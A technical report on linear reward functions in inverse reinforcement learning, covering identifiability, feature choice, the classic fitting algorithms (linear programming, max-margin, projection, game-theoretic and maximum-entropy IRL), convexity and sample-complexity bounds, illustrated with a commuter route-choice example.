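# Linear reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning: what they save and where they fail to fit

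## What is inferred from behaviour, and what makes a reward linear

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what the agent is trying to achieve, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists later uses, including helicopter manoeuvres and predicting the routes of taxis and pedestrians.

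The usual motive for inferring a reward from behaviour is that people can often do a task well without being able to write its reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They doubted they could put numbers on "driving well", though both could drive. Arora and Doshi point out that a small change in the environment can make a rule copied directly from the driver's actions useless, while the reward still applies.

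Anyone who uses IRL must choose a form for the reward before fitting it. According to Baimukashev, Kyrki and Alcan (2024), the usual choice is a linear combination of features, which are numbers computed from the agent's situation. How strong an assumption this is depends almost entirely on the features.

### The forward problem and its inverse

Most work on IRL describes behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP). For a commuter driving to work, the states are the junctions she can be at, together with the time of day if traffic matters. The actions are the roads out of each junction. Transition probabilities give the chance that she arrives at a given place and time, since a road may be jammed. The reward R assigns a number to each step, here a negative one because every stretch of road takes her time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later.

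A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t. (Letting R depend on the action as well changes nothing of substance.) The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest value.

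The inverse problem starts with the same MDP without R, plus a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from an agent called the expert. The output is a reward that best explains the demonstrations. The strictest reading of "best explains" requires the expert's policy to be optimal for the inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng require only that the expert be trying to optimise it, "without necessarily succeeding", and maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert chooses better behaviour exponentially more often than worse. Route choice is a real application as well as a convenient example. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes work by Barnes and colleagues that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

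### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose the commuter chooses a motorway that takes 20 minutes and costs $4 in tolls over a free back road that takes 32 minutes. She may value her time, but she may also dislike bends or like the coffee at the service station. Or she may care about nothing at all, in which case every route is optimal, including the motorway.

That last possibility never goes away. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the condition that Ng and Russell proved for a finite set of states. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action $a_1$, let $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for that action and for any alternative, and list the rewards of the states in a vector R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a,

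$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state if the expert follows the same policy from there. So the inequality requires the expert's action to lead to states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action. R = 0 always satisfies it. If R is a solution, so is 2R, and the sum of any two solutions is also a solution.

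*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that no algorithm can always tell an indifferent agent from one with real preferences. An agent with zero reward may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with some non-trivial reward would. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would therefore have to misjudge the other.

Less trivial rewards raise the same problem. If the commuter receives a bonus for reaching a certain bridge and loses the same bonus, suitably discounted, when she leaves it, her totals do not change, so neither does her best route. The general version, called potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on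 the route. Optimal behaviour also stays the same when reward is moved between the possible next states while the average for each state and action is kept fixed.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on how many dimensions of the reward these two changes leave undetermined. If the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state, the rewards that give every policy the same value as a given reward does form a space of at least |S||A|(|S|−1) + |S| − 1 dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a toy town of ten junctions with four roads out of each, the reward is a list of 400 numbers, and it can vary in at least 369 dimensions without changing the value of any policy. Demonstrations come from only one policy, so they narrow down the reward even less than knowing the value of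 every policy would.

An expert who follows the maximum-entropy model gives more away, because the probabilities of the actions she rejects carry information too. But even her exact policy leaves one free number for each state and time step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the known formula: for any function ν of state and time that is zero at the end, the reward

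$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a|s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

makes the policy π optimal. The last two terms are potential shaping again (with the sign of Φ reversed).

Arora and Doshi argue that comparing an inferred reward number by number with the true one is not useful, since rescaling a reward or adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They recommend comparing the policies' values under the true reward. In this report, this measure is called the expected value difference. It is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Calculating it requires knowing the true reward, so in practice it can be used only in simulations.

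### The weighted sum

Something other than the demonstrations has to narrow the field, and the classical restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k given features:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here φ(s) is the vector of features, which the analyst knows, and w is the vector of weights, which she wants to infer. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature records whether the car has just collided with another car, and a second records whether it is in the middle lane.

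The value of a policy then takes a very simple form. Substitute the weighted sum into the definition of value and move the weights outside, which one may do because they are the same at every step:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

$$= w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

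The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature accumulated by following π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so these k numbers are enough to value even a complicated policy under any reward of this form.

For the commuter, let the features be minutes and dollars, and leave out discounting since every trip ends. The motorway has μ = (20, 4) and the back road has μ = (32, 0). Give a minute the weight −1 and a dollar the weight −v. The motorway is then worth −20 − 4v and the back road −32, so her taking the motorway implies that v is at most 3. If the toll goes up to $6 and she switches to the back road, v is at least 2. Two observed choices have placed the cost of a dollar, for her, between two and three minutes. (How to do this systematically, with many features and noisy behaviour, is the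 business of the fitting algorithms.)

Two of the ambiguities remain, since setting both weights to zero still explains everything and doubling both changes no choice. Analysts deal with these by convention. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which fits weights to stated preferences instead of demonstrations, sets the length of w to one because only its direction matters. The weighted sum does remove most of the shaping. For example, it excludes a bonus for reaching the bridge, because that bonus is not a combination of minutes and dollars.

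The same step discards information that the commuter might care about. A motorway that takes 10 minutes on half of all days and 30 on the other half has the same expected travel time as one that always takes 20, but a commuter who dreads being late would not treat them alike. If we add a feature for this, such as whether she arrived after nine, her reward is again a weighted sum.

### Linear in which features?

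A reward is linear only relative to a list of features, which can be any functions of the state. The quadratic costs that engineers often use to design controllers are therefore linear in suitable features. For a cart with position p and velocity u, such a cost is $q_1p^2 + q_2pu + q_3u^2$, a weighted sum of the features $p^2$, $pu$ and $u^2$. An unknown target position c can also be absorbed into the weights, because $(p-c)^2 = p^2 - 2cp + c^2$ is a weighted sum of $p^2$, $p$ and a constant. An unknown threshold, such as the distance below which a driver starts to feel unsafe, cannot be absorbed in this way. Baimukashev and colleagues observe that in continuous state spaces the raw state variables are too limited to serve as features, so they build a set of candidate features from polynomials.

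If the features can be chosen freely, the assumption of linearity does not rule out any reward on states. If each state has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the weight on each indicator is the reward of that state, so every reward on states is linear. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes an even simpler way to get the same result, which is to let one of the features be the reward itself.

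Abbeel and Ng ran a simulation on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. They divided the grid into 64 square regions of 256 cells each, with one indicator feature per region. An indicator for every cell would have allowed any reward over the states. With only 64 indicators, a linear reward must give all 256 cells in a region the same value. That assumption holds in the simulation because they generated the reward that way.

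The substantive assumption is therefore that the analyst knows in advance a short list of features that includes everything that matters to the expert. Arora and Doshi's helicopter example used 24 features. Shi and Knox describe drawing up such a list by repeatedly asking why each goal matters until the answers stop changing. For a driver, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time, measurable as trip duration in seconds, while avoiding tolls and saving fuel are both ways to reduce trip cost. The procedure helps remove duplicates but is less of a safeguard against omissions. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names such omissions as a limitation of methods that start from predefined reward features, which may miss important aspects of the environment.

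### Ng and Russell's reasons

According to Shi and Knox, Ng and Russell adopted the linear form in 2000 because they considered it necessary for computational feasibility and generally sufficient. They also said that it worked with a representative subset of states and allowed constraints to be relaxed with penalty terms. They advised putting nonlinearity in the basis functions, another name for the features.

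The first reason is clearest for large problems. With infinitely many states, one cannot store a separate reward for each, but one can store k weights, and the optimality conditions stay linear in those weights. Ng and Russell could therefore solve the whole problem by linear programming, which is standard and efficient. There are also infinitely many conditions, which is presumably why they use a representative subset. The penalties are there because, with a fixed list of features, no nonzero weighting may make the expert exactly optimal, so the method has to allow violations of the conditions and penalise them.

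"Necessary" has held up less well than "generally sufficient", because limits on computing power no longer force anyone to keep the list short. The Google Maps work that Rawat and Rust describe fitted 360 million parameters. Convenience is still a reason to use a linear reward. Econometric models of dynamic choice in the tradition of Rust's 1987 work commonly use the same weighted-sum payoff. Shi and Knox choose it today partly because people can read the weights and partly because their fitting method makes geometric sense only for a linear reward.

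### Bias and variance

The remaining reason to keep the list short is statistical. An inferred reward can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the error that would remain however many demonstrations one collected, because the chosen form of reward cannot match the true one. Variance is how much the inferred reward would change if one collected new demonstrations from the same expert.

Suppose a second commuter faces the same two roads, but the slower one runs along a lake, and the view is worth five minutes to her. She values a dollar at 2.5 minutes, so she will switch to the lake road once the motorway toll passes $2.80, the point at which 20 + 2.5 × 2.80 equals 32 − 5. An analyst whose only features are minutes and dollars sees her accept 12 extra minutes to avoid a $2.80 toll and infers that she values a dollar at about 4.3 minutes. Watching more trips on these roads will only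 make him more confident in that estimate. The error also affects predictions about other roads. Given two roads without a view, one of which saves ten minutes for $3, she would pay, but his fitted reward predicts that she would not.

He could protect himself by giving every stretch of road its own weight, which would account for the lake and anything else about particular places. But the weight on a road she drove twice would then be estimated from only two trips, and it might reverse when he added next month's records. For roads she never drove, he would know only that she had avoided them. Rawat and Rust describe the same tension in the related problem of approximating value functions, where the estimate approaches the truth only if the number of basis functions and the number of sample points grow together at suitable rates.

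## Fitting the weights and what linearity saves

Once an analyst has chosen k features, she has k weights left to find. Because a policy's value is w · μ(π), she can treat every policy as a point in k-dimensional space and every weighting as a direction in that space. Ng and Russell searched for weights that give the expert's actions clearly higher value than the alternatives. The next methods searched for a policy as good as the expert's and used the weights only as a means of finding it. Maximum-entropy IRL returned to estimating the weights themselves, based on how often the expert makes each choice.

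### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell's condition for the expert to be optimal compares only the values of next states. In Oh's derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the current state's reward drops out because it is the same for every action. For a fixed policy, the next-state values are linear in the rewards, and hence in the weights, so each comparison is a linear inequality.

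The zero reward still satisfies the inequalities. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* rules it out with a heuristic that prefers the reward separating the expert's policy most widely from worse ones. In the version in Brown University's 2024 lecture slides, the objective adds up the expert's advantage over each alternative action in each state, and a cap on the reward keeps the total finite. An optional term subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most places. The whole problem is linear, or can easily be made so, and a standard solver finds the best reward in a single run.

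The commuter's choice of the $4 motorway over the back road shows what the heuristic does with little data. Write $w_m$ for the weight on a minute and $w_d$ for the weight on a dollar. The motorway's advantage is

$$w \cdot \big[(20, 4) - (32, 0)\big] = -12w_m + 4w_d.$$

If the cap keeps each weight between −1 and 1, the largest advantage comes from $w_m = -1$ and $w_d = +1$. These weights imply that she hates driving and enjoys paying tolls. A penalty λ between 4 and 12 sets the dollar weight to zero, because each unit of that weight adds only 4 to the advantage. The weights then imply that she hates driving and doesn't care about money. A penalty above 12 sets both weights to zero. A linear programme typically has its optimum at a corner of the permitted region, and with only one observed choice, the cap and the penalty largely determine which corner is selected.

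More choices help. If we add the day when the toll was $6 and she took the back road, require both choices to be optimal, and drop the penalty, the weights that maximize the total advantage are $w_d = -1$ and $w_m$ anywhere between −1/2 and −1/3. This is the same range of two to three minutes per dollar as before.

That calculation requires the analyst to know the expert's whole policy, or at least her choice at each comparison. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It estimates the values of policies by averaging over sampled runs, and linearity reduces the computation because one estimate of a policy's feature expectations can be reused for every weighting. Brown University's slides nevertheless describe the original algorithm as not very practical or efficient, though an important first step.

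### Max-margin and projection

Abbeel and Ng keep the idea of a margin but change the goal. They want a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, which they write $\mu_E$. Their max-margin method starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats a short loop:

1. Find the weights w, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
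2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ, compute its feature expectations, and add it to the collection.

Limiting the length of w turns the linear programme into a quadratic one. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two sets of points, which here are the expert's feature expectations and those of the collected policies.

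The projection method replaces step 1 with a formula. It keeps a single running point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and uses the weights $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. In other words, it rewards each feature in proportion to how far the running point falls short of the expert on it. When the planner (any algorithm that computes an optimal policy for a given reward) returns a policy with feature expectations μ, the method draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to μ and moves to the point on it closest to the expert:

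$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \frac{(\mu - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E - \bar\mu)}{(\mu - \bar\mu)\cdot(\mu - \bar\mu)}\,(\mu - \bar\mu)$$

Suppose a driving example has two features, being in the right lane and keeping a long gap to the car ahead. We rescale the discounted total for each feature so that it reads as a share of time. The expert has $\mu_E = (0.6, 0.4)$ and the starting policy has $(0.2, 0.2)$, so they are about 0.45 apart.

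The first weights are (0.6, 0.4) − (0.2, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2). Under them the planner returns a policy with (0.8, 0.2), which stays in the right lane but tailgates. The line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.2) is horizontal, so its closest point to the expert is (0.6, 0.2). The fraction in the formula is 0.24/0.36 = 2/3, which puts this point two thirds of the way along the line. The distance to the expert is now 0.2.

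The running point matches the expert on lanes and falls short by 0.2 on gaps, so the new weights are (0, 0.2). The planner returns a policy with (0.3, 0.8), which keeps long gaps but neglects the right lane. The step from (0.6, 0.2) to this policy is (−0.3, 0.6), and the fraction of it to take is 0.12/0.45, or about 0.27. This moves the running point to (0.52, 0.36), about 0.09 from the expert.

The next weights would be (0.08, 0.04), which point in the same direction as the first ones. The planner would therefore return (0.8, 0.2) again, and the distance would fall only to about 0.07. The weights swing back and forth to correct whatever is missing at each step, so they are not an estimate of what the driver wants.

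The max-margin method does better on these numbers. It makes the same first two calls to the planner as the projection method, but it keeps all three policies and may mix them in any proportions. A mixture of 1/18 starting policy, 11/18 tailgating policy and 6/18 long-gap policy reproduces (0.6, 0.4) exactly. The projection method's running point still has about 24% of its mixture on the useless starting policy, and only further steps can reduce that share. The example may favor max-margin, though. On grids with 64 features, averaged over 40 runs, Abbeel and Ng found that the two methods converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

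The driver follows a mixture by picking one policy at random before setting off and keeping to it for the whole trip. The mixture matches the expert on average, but on any given trip the driver either tailgates in the right lane or drifts about with long gaps. An analyst who finds that unacceptable can inspect the policies and choose one. She needs to inspect at most k + 1 of them, because any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points.

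### Why matching the features is enough

Suppose that the true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi$, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and that a policy π comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. The difference between their returns is

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

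The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step holds because the length of a vector is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The derivation does not depend on the particular $w^*$. If π matches the expert exactly, it earns the same return under every weighting, including the true one, so the analyst can stop without learning the true weights. For instance, after two projection steps, the return of the mixture at (0.52, 0.36) is within 0.09 of the driver's, provided her reward is some weighting of lanes and gaps.

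Matching is also necessary for the guarantee to hold under every weighting. If $\mu(\pi)$ differs from $\mu_E$, the two policies have different returns when the weights equal $\mu(\pi) - \mu_E$.

The guarantee holds only in the environment where the analyst did the matching. If a road closes, μ(π) changes, and the mixture of old policies may do badly while the expert adapts. To plan for the new road network, the analyst does need weights, and those from the last iteration have no guarantee. Matching is therefore good for copying behaviour in the same environment but poor for finding a reward to use in another.

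The weights may still look sensible. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated highway, using 15 features. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For careful driving that favored the right lane, the fitted weights were −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right lane. For driving aimed at hitting other cars, the weight on collisions was +0.234. They judged that the learned policies reproduced all five styles, although the match was sometimes loose. In the car-hitting style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the selected policy spent 32%.

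How many iterations does all this take? For both methods Abbeel and Ng prove a bound of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}.$$

The geometry behind it is simple. The planner's policy is the best one in the direction from the running point to the expert, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. A line from the running point to the new policy must therefore pass closer to the expert than the running point was. Since all feature expectations lie in a box with sides of length 1/(1−γ), the line cannot miss by too much, and until the distance falls below ε each step multiplies it by at most

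$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}}.$$

This bound is very conservative. With 15 features and an accuracy of 0.1, measured as a share of time, it allows about 11,000 iterations, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran 30 in the driving simulation.

### Playing a game against the weights

Matching limits the apprentice to roughly the expert's performance, even when the expert does badly. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that limit by also assuming that the analyst knows the sign of each feature's weight. She can then define every feature as something the expert wants more of, which makes the weights nonnegative, and they scale the weights to sum to 1.

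They set up a game in which the apprentice picks a mixture of policies ψ and an imagined opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w}\,\big[w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big]$$

The payoff is linear in both the weights and the mixture proportions, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies and it makes no difference who moves first. If the opponent commits to w first, the apprentice can reply with the optimal policy for w, which is at least as good as the expert's, so v* is never negative.

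The algorithm plays this game repeatedly, starting with equal weights. In each round, the planner finds an optimal policy for the current weights, and the analyst computes its feature expectations. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by a number below 1, which is smaller the more the policy's expectation for that feature exceeds the expert's, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

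In the driving example, suppose that the three policies above are the only ones available to mix and that the game runs for 100 rounds. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the long-gap policy is worth 0.55 and the tailgating policy 0.50, so the planner returns the long-gap policy. That policy is 0.3 below the expert on the right lane and 0.4 above on gaps, so the weights shift to about (0.505, 0.495). After ten such updates, the weight on the right lane is high enough that the planner switches to the tailgating policy, and from then on it goes back and forth between the two. Given enough rounds, the mixture approaches 7/11 tailgating and 4/11 long-gap, which has feature expectations of about (0.618, 0.418).

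The apprentice beats the expert on both features, so it earns more than she does for any nonnegative weights. This is possible because the expert's point, (0.6, 0.4), lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies, so for any nonzero weights at least one of the three earns more than she does. Either she is driving imperfectly or she cares about something the features leave out, and in the second case the apprentice's gain may not be real.

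All of the gain comes from knowing the signs of the weights. Syed and Schapire show that when the signs are unknown, one can add a negated copy of each feature, which roughly doubles the number of features. Exceeding the expert on a feature then means falling short on its copy, so v* drops to zero and the game reduces to matching the expert's feature expectations. They also set $\mu_E$ to zero to run the game without an expert, which gives the policy with the best worst case over the permitted weights.

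The number of rounds grows with ln k, while the corresponding term in the projection bound is k ln k. The difference matters only when there are many features. With 15 features, an accuracy of 0.1 and no planning or estimation errors, their condition also comes to about 11,000 rounds. With 1,000 features, it comes to about 28,000, while the projection bound is more than a million.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

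Matching leaves open which policy to choose, since many mixtures may have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict taxi routes, settle this by choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match. It is the distribution that commits to nothing beyond what the matching requires. If actions have certain outcomes, it gives a path ζ the probability

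$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along the path and Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. The result is one policy that randomises as it goes, instead of a draw among fixed policies at the start of the day.

Fitting the weights means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w)$, where $\tilde f$ is the expert's average feature total. The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of $f_\zeta$ under the model, so

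$$\text{gradient} = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta.$$

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If the expert spends more time in the right lane than the model predicts, gradient ascent raises the weight on the right lane. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the feature expectations match and the guarantee above applies.

Suppose that the commuter takes the $4 motorway on 73% of days, so her averages are 23.2 minutes and $2.92. A first guess of −1 per minute and −2.5 per dollar makes the motorway better by 2 units. The motorway then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, and the predicted averages are 21.4 minutes and $3.52. The gradient is her averages minus the predicted ones, about (1.8, −0.6), so the fit improves if the minute weight moves towards zero and the dollar weight becomes more negative.

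Unlike in the linear programme, the overall size of the weights now matters, because larger weights describe a more consistent commuter. Halving both weights halves the motorway's lead to 1 unit and lowers its probability to 73%, which fits the data exactly. But many other weightings fit the same data equally well, since one toll level gives one equation for two unknowns. If she also takes the motorway on 27% of the days when it costs $6, the weights must be about −0.41 per minute and −0.99 per dollar, so a dollar is worth about 2.4 minutes to her.

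A real road network has too many paths to enumerate, because their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the model's feature expectations in two sweeps. For each state, the backward sweep sums the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that could follow, and these sums give the probability of each action. The forward sweep begins at the starting position and applies those probabilities step by step to get the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the second term of the gradient.

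Random transitions require an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. The approximation is reasonable if randomness has little effect on behaviour. Otherwise, it treats the expert as risk-seeking. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The certain action gets a score of e, about 2.7, and the risky one gets the average of 1 and e², about 4.2. The model would then expect the expert to choose the risky action 61% of the time, although both actions have the same average reward.

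### What is convex, and in what

A loss is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Any minimum a gradient method reaches on such a loss is global, so the fit doesn't depend on where the search started.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the min-max version of the entropy approach. According to them it is the basis of maximum causal entropy IRL, a 2010 successor to the path model above. Its loss for a reward r is

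$$L(r) = \max_\pi \big[\text{return of } \pi \text{ under } r + \beta H(\pi)\big] - \text{return of the demonstrations under } r.$$

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's action choices, summed over the steps, and β > 0 sets how much randomness the model expects. (In the gambling example, this model makes the two actions equally likely.)

For each policy, the expression in brackets is a linear function of r plus a constant. The maximum of such functions is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the return of the demonstrations, which is linear in r. So L is convex in r whether transitions are deterministic or random, and the argument doesn't use features.

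With a linear reward, the analyst searches over the weights w instead of over r. Because r = w · φ is linear in w, a loss that is convex in r is also convex in w. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is the model's feature expectations minus the expert's, which is the same gap as before with the sign reversed.

With a neural network, the loss is still convex in the reward, but the reward is no longer linear in the parameters, so the loss need not be convex in them. A simple example has two parameters, u and v, and a reward equal to their product. The expert chooses between an action with reward r = uv and one with reward zero, and takes the first 73% of the time. With β = 1, the loss is log(1 + e^r) − 0.73r. It is about 0.58 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but 0.69 at the midpoint (0, 0), so it is not convex in u and v. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so a gradient-based search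 that starts there never moves. With a single weight w in place of uv, the loss is convex and its gradient is zero only at the minimum.

Convexity does not make the weights unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when the loss has no curvature in the direction between them, and that these flat directions are the same everywhere. The example of the commuter with one toll level has a flat direction, since adding 1 to the minute weight and 3 to the dollar weight changes the motorway's lead by −12 + 12 = 0. In a case like this, two analysts who start from different guesses may infer different weights for her, even though both sets of weights predict the same behaviour.

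Maximum likelihood looks like the same method, and often it is. It picks the reward under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable, again assuming an expert who randomises in the way that the entropy term implies. For any trajectory, the two losses are related by

$$\text{min-max loss} + \text{luck} = \beta \times \text{negative log-likelihood of the actions}.$$

The luck term sums, over the steps, the value of the state the expert reached minus the average value of the states she might have reached. If transitions are deterministic, the term is zero, so the losses agree up to the factor β and both are convex. If transitions are random, it averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, but not over the finite number an analyst has. The luck term is not convex in the reward, so adding it can make the total loss non-convex.

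Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens with a two-step example. The expert starts in state x. Action a leads to state y for certain, while action b leads to y or back to x with equal chances. In the second step, action a earns $\theta_x$ in x or $\theta_y$ in y, and action b earns nothing. The only demonstration shows an expert who took b, landed in y and then took a. With β = 1, the losses at two weightings and at their midpoint are as follows (the min-max values come from applying the definition above to their example):

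| Weights $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 | 0.28 |

The likelihood is lower at the midpoint between (2, 4) and (−4, 2) than at either end. The expert's first action, b, is a poor way of reaching y. It is less surprising if x is also worth reaching, as at (2, 4), or if y is worth less, as at (−4, 2). At the midpoint, x is unattractive and y is still valuable, so b is hardest to explain. The likelihood is therefore not concave in the two weights, even though the reward is linear in them.

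Ziebart and colleagues had noted in a footnote that the likelihood for random transitions is not convex, and they suggested an iterative workaround. The 2026 proof settles the point, but it doesn't make min-max better in every respect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to use demonstrations more efficiently when transitions are random. It is still unknown whether any method is both efficient with data and tractable to compute.

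A very rich reward class can make min-max IRL equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. This happens when the reward class consists of β times the log-probabilities of every policy in the class that behavioural cloning chooses from. Anything IRL adds to behavioural cloning must therefore come from restricting the reward, for example to a short weighted sum.

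### What linearity does not save

Most of these methods solve a planning problem every time they change the weights. Abbeel and Ng's method runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in every iteration. Syed and Schapire identify two computationally intensive steps in each round of their own method, finding an optimal policy and computing its feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method has the same two steps. The backward and forward sweeps of maximum-entropy IRL are similar. Ng and Russell's linear programme for a known policy is the exception, because it only has to evaluate the expert's policy. However, it requires the expert's action in every state, which few analysts know.

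The min-max loss can be treated as a game between one player who chooses the weights and another who chooses the policy. The weight player's problem is linear, and a simple gradient step handles it, but the policy player still has to solve a planning problem for each new reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the policy player could instead improve its policy a little in each round, and that researchers have proved guarantees for such updates in small tabular problems and in environments with a special linear structure. The error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Other methods avoid the repeated planning in different ways.

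A general-purpose planner takes each state's reward as a number and works the same way whether a weighted sum or a neural network produced it. Thirty iterations on Abbeel and Ng's grid required solving a 16,384-state MDP thirty times, and a nonlinear reward would not have slowed any of those solutions.

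## How many demonstrations a linear reward needs

A linear reward reduces what the analyst has to learn about the expert. Abbeel and Ng's methods, Syed and Schapire's game and maximum-entropy IRL use the demonstrations only to estimate her k feature expectations, $\mu_E$. The examples so far have mostly treated these as known. In practice, the analyst estimates them by averaging the discounted feature totals over m recorded trajectories, so the estimates have sampling error.

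### A sufficient number of trajectories

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a policy whose return is at most ε below the expert's if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here m is the number of trajectories and k is the number of features, each between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses ε, the tolerated shortfall in total discounted reward, and δ, the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. γ is the discount factor and the logarithm is natural. As before, the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so no step can earn more than 1 and no policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ) in total. The tolerated shortfall is therefore a fraction ε(1−γ) of the maximum return.

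The proof first multiplies every feature total by 1−γ, which puts it between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent totals then differs from its true mean by more than τ with probability at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. The probability that at least one of k features is off by that much is at most k times that bound, so k appears inside a logarithm when we solve for m.

The k in front of the logarithm arises because each feature's estimate must be more accurate when there are more features. Abbeel and Ng allow half of ε for the algorithm's imperfect match, so the vector of estimates must be within ε/2 of $\mu_E$ in Euclidean distance. They ensure this by requiring every entry to be within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ of its true value. Improving accuracy by a factor of √k takes k times as many trajectories.

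With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. If the analyst tolerates a shortfall of 10 and a 10% risk, the bound requires about 92,000 trajectories for 64 features, which would take about 126 years to record at two drives a day. For 16,384 features, one for each cell of a 128 by 128 grid, it requires about 42 million trajectories.

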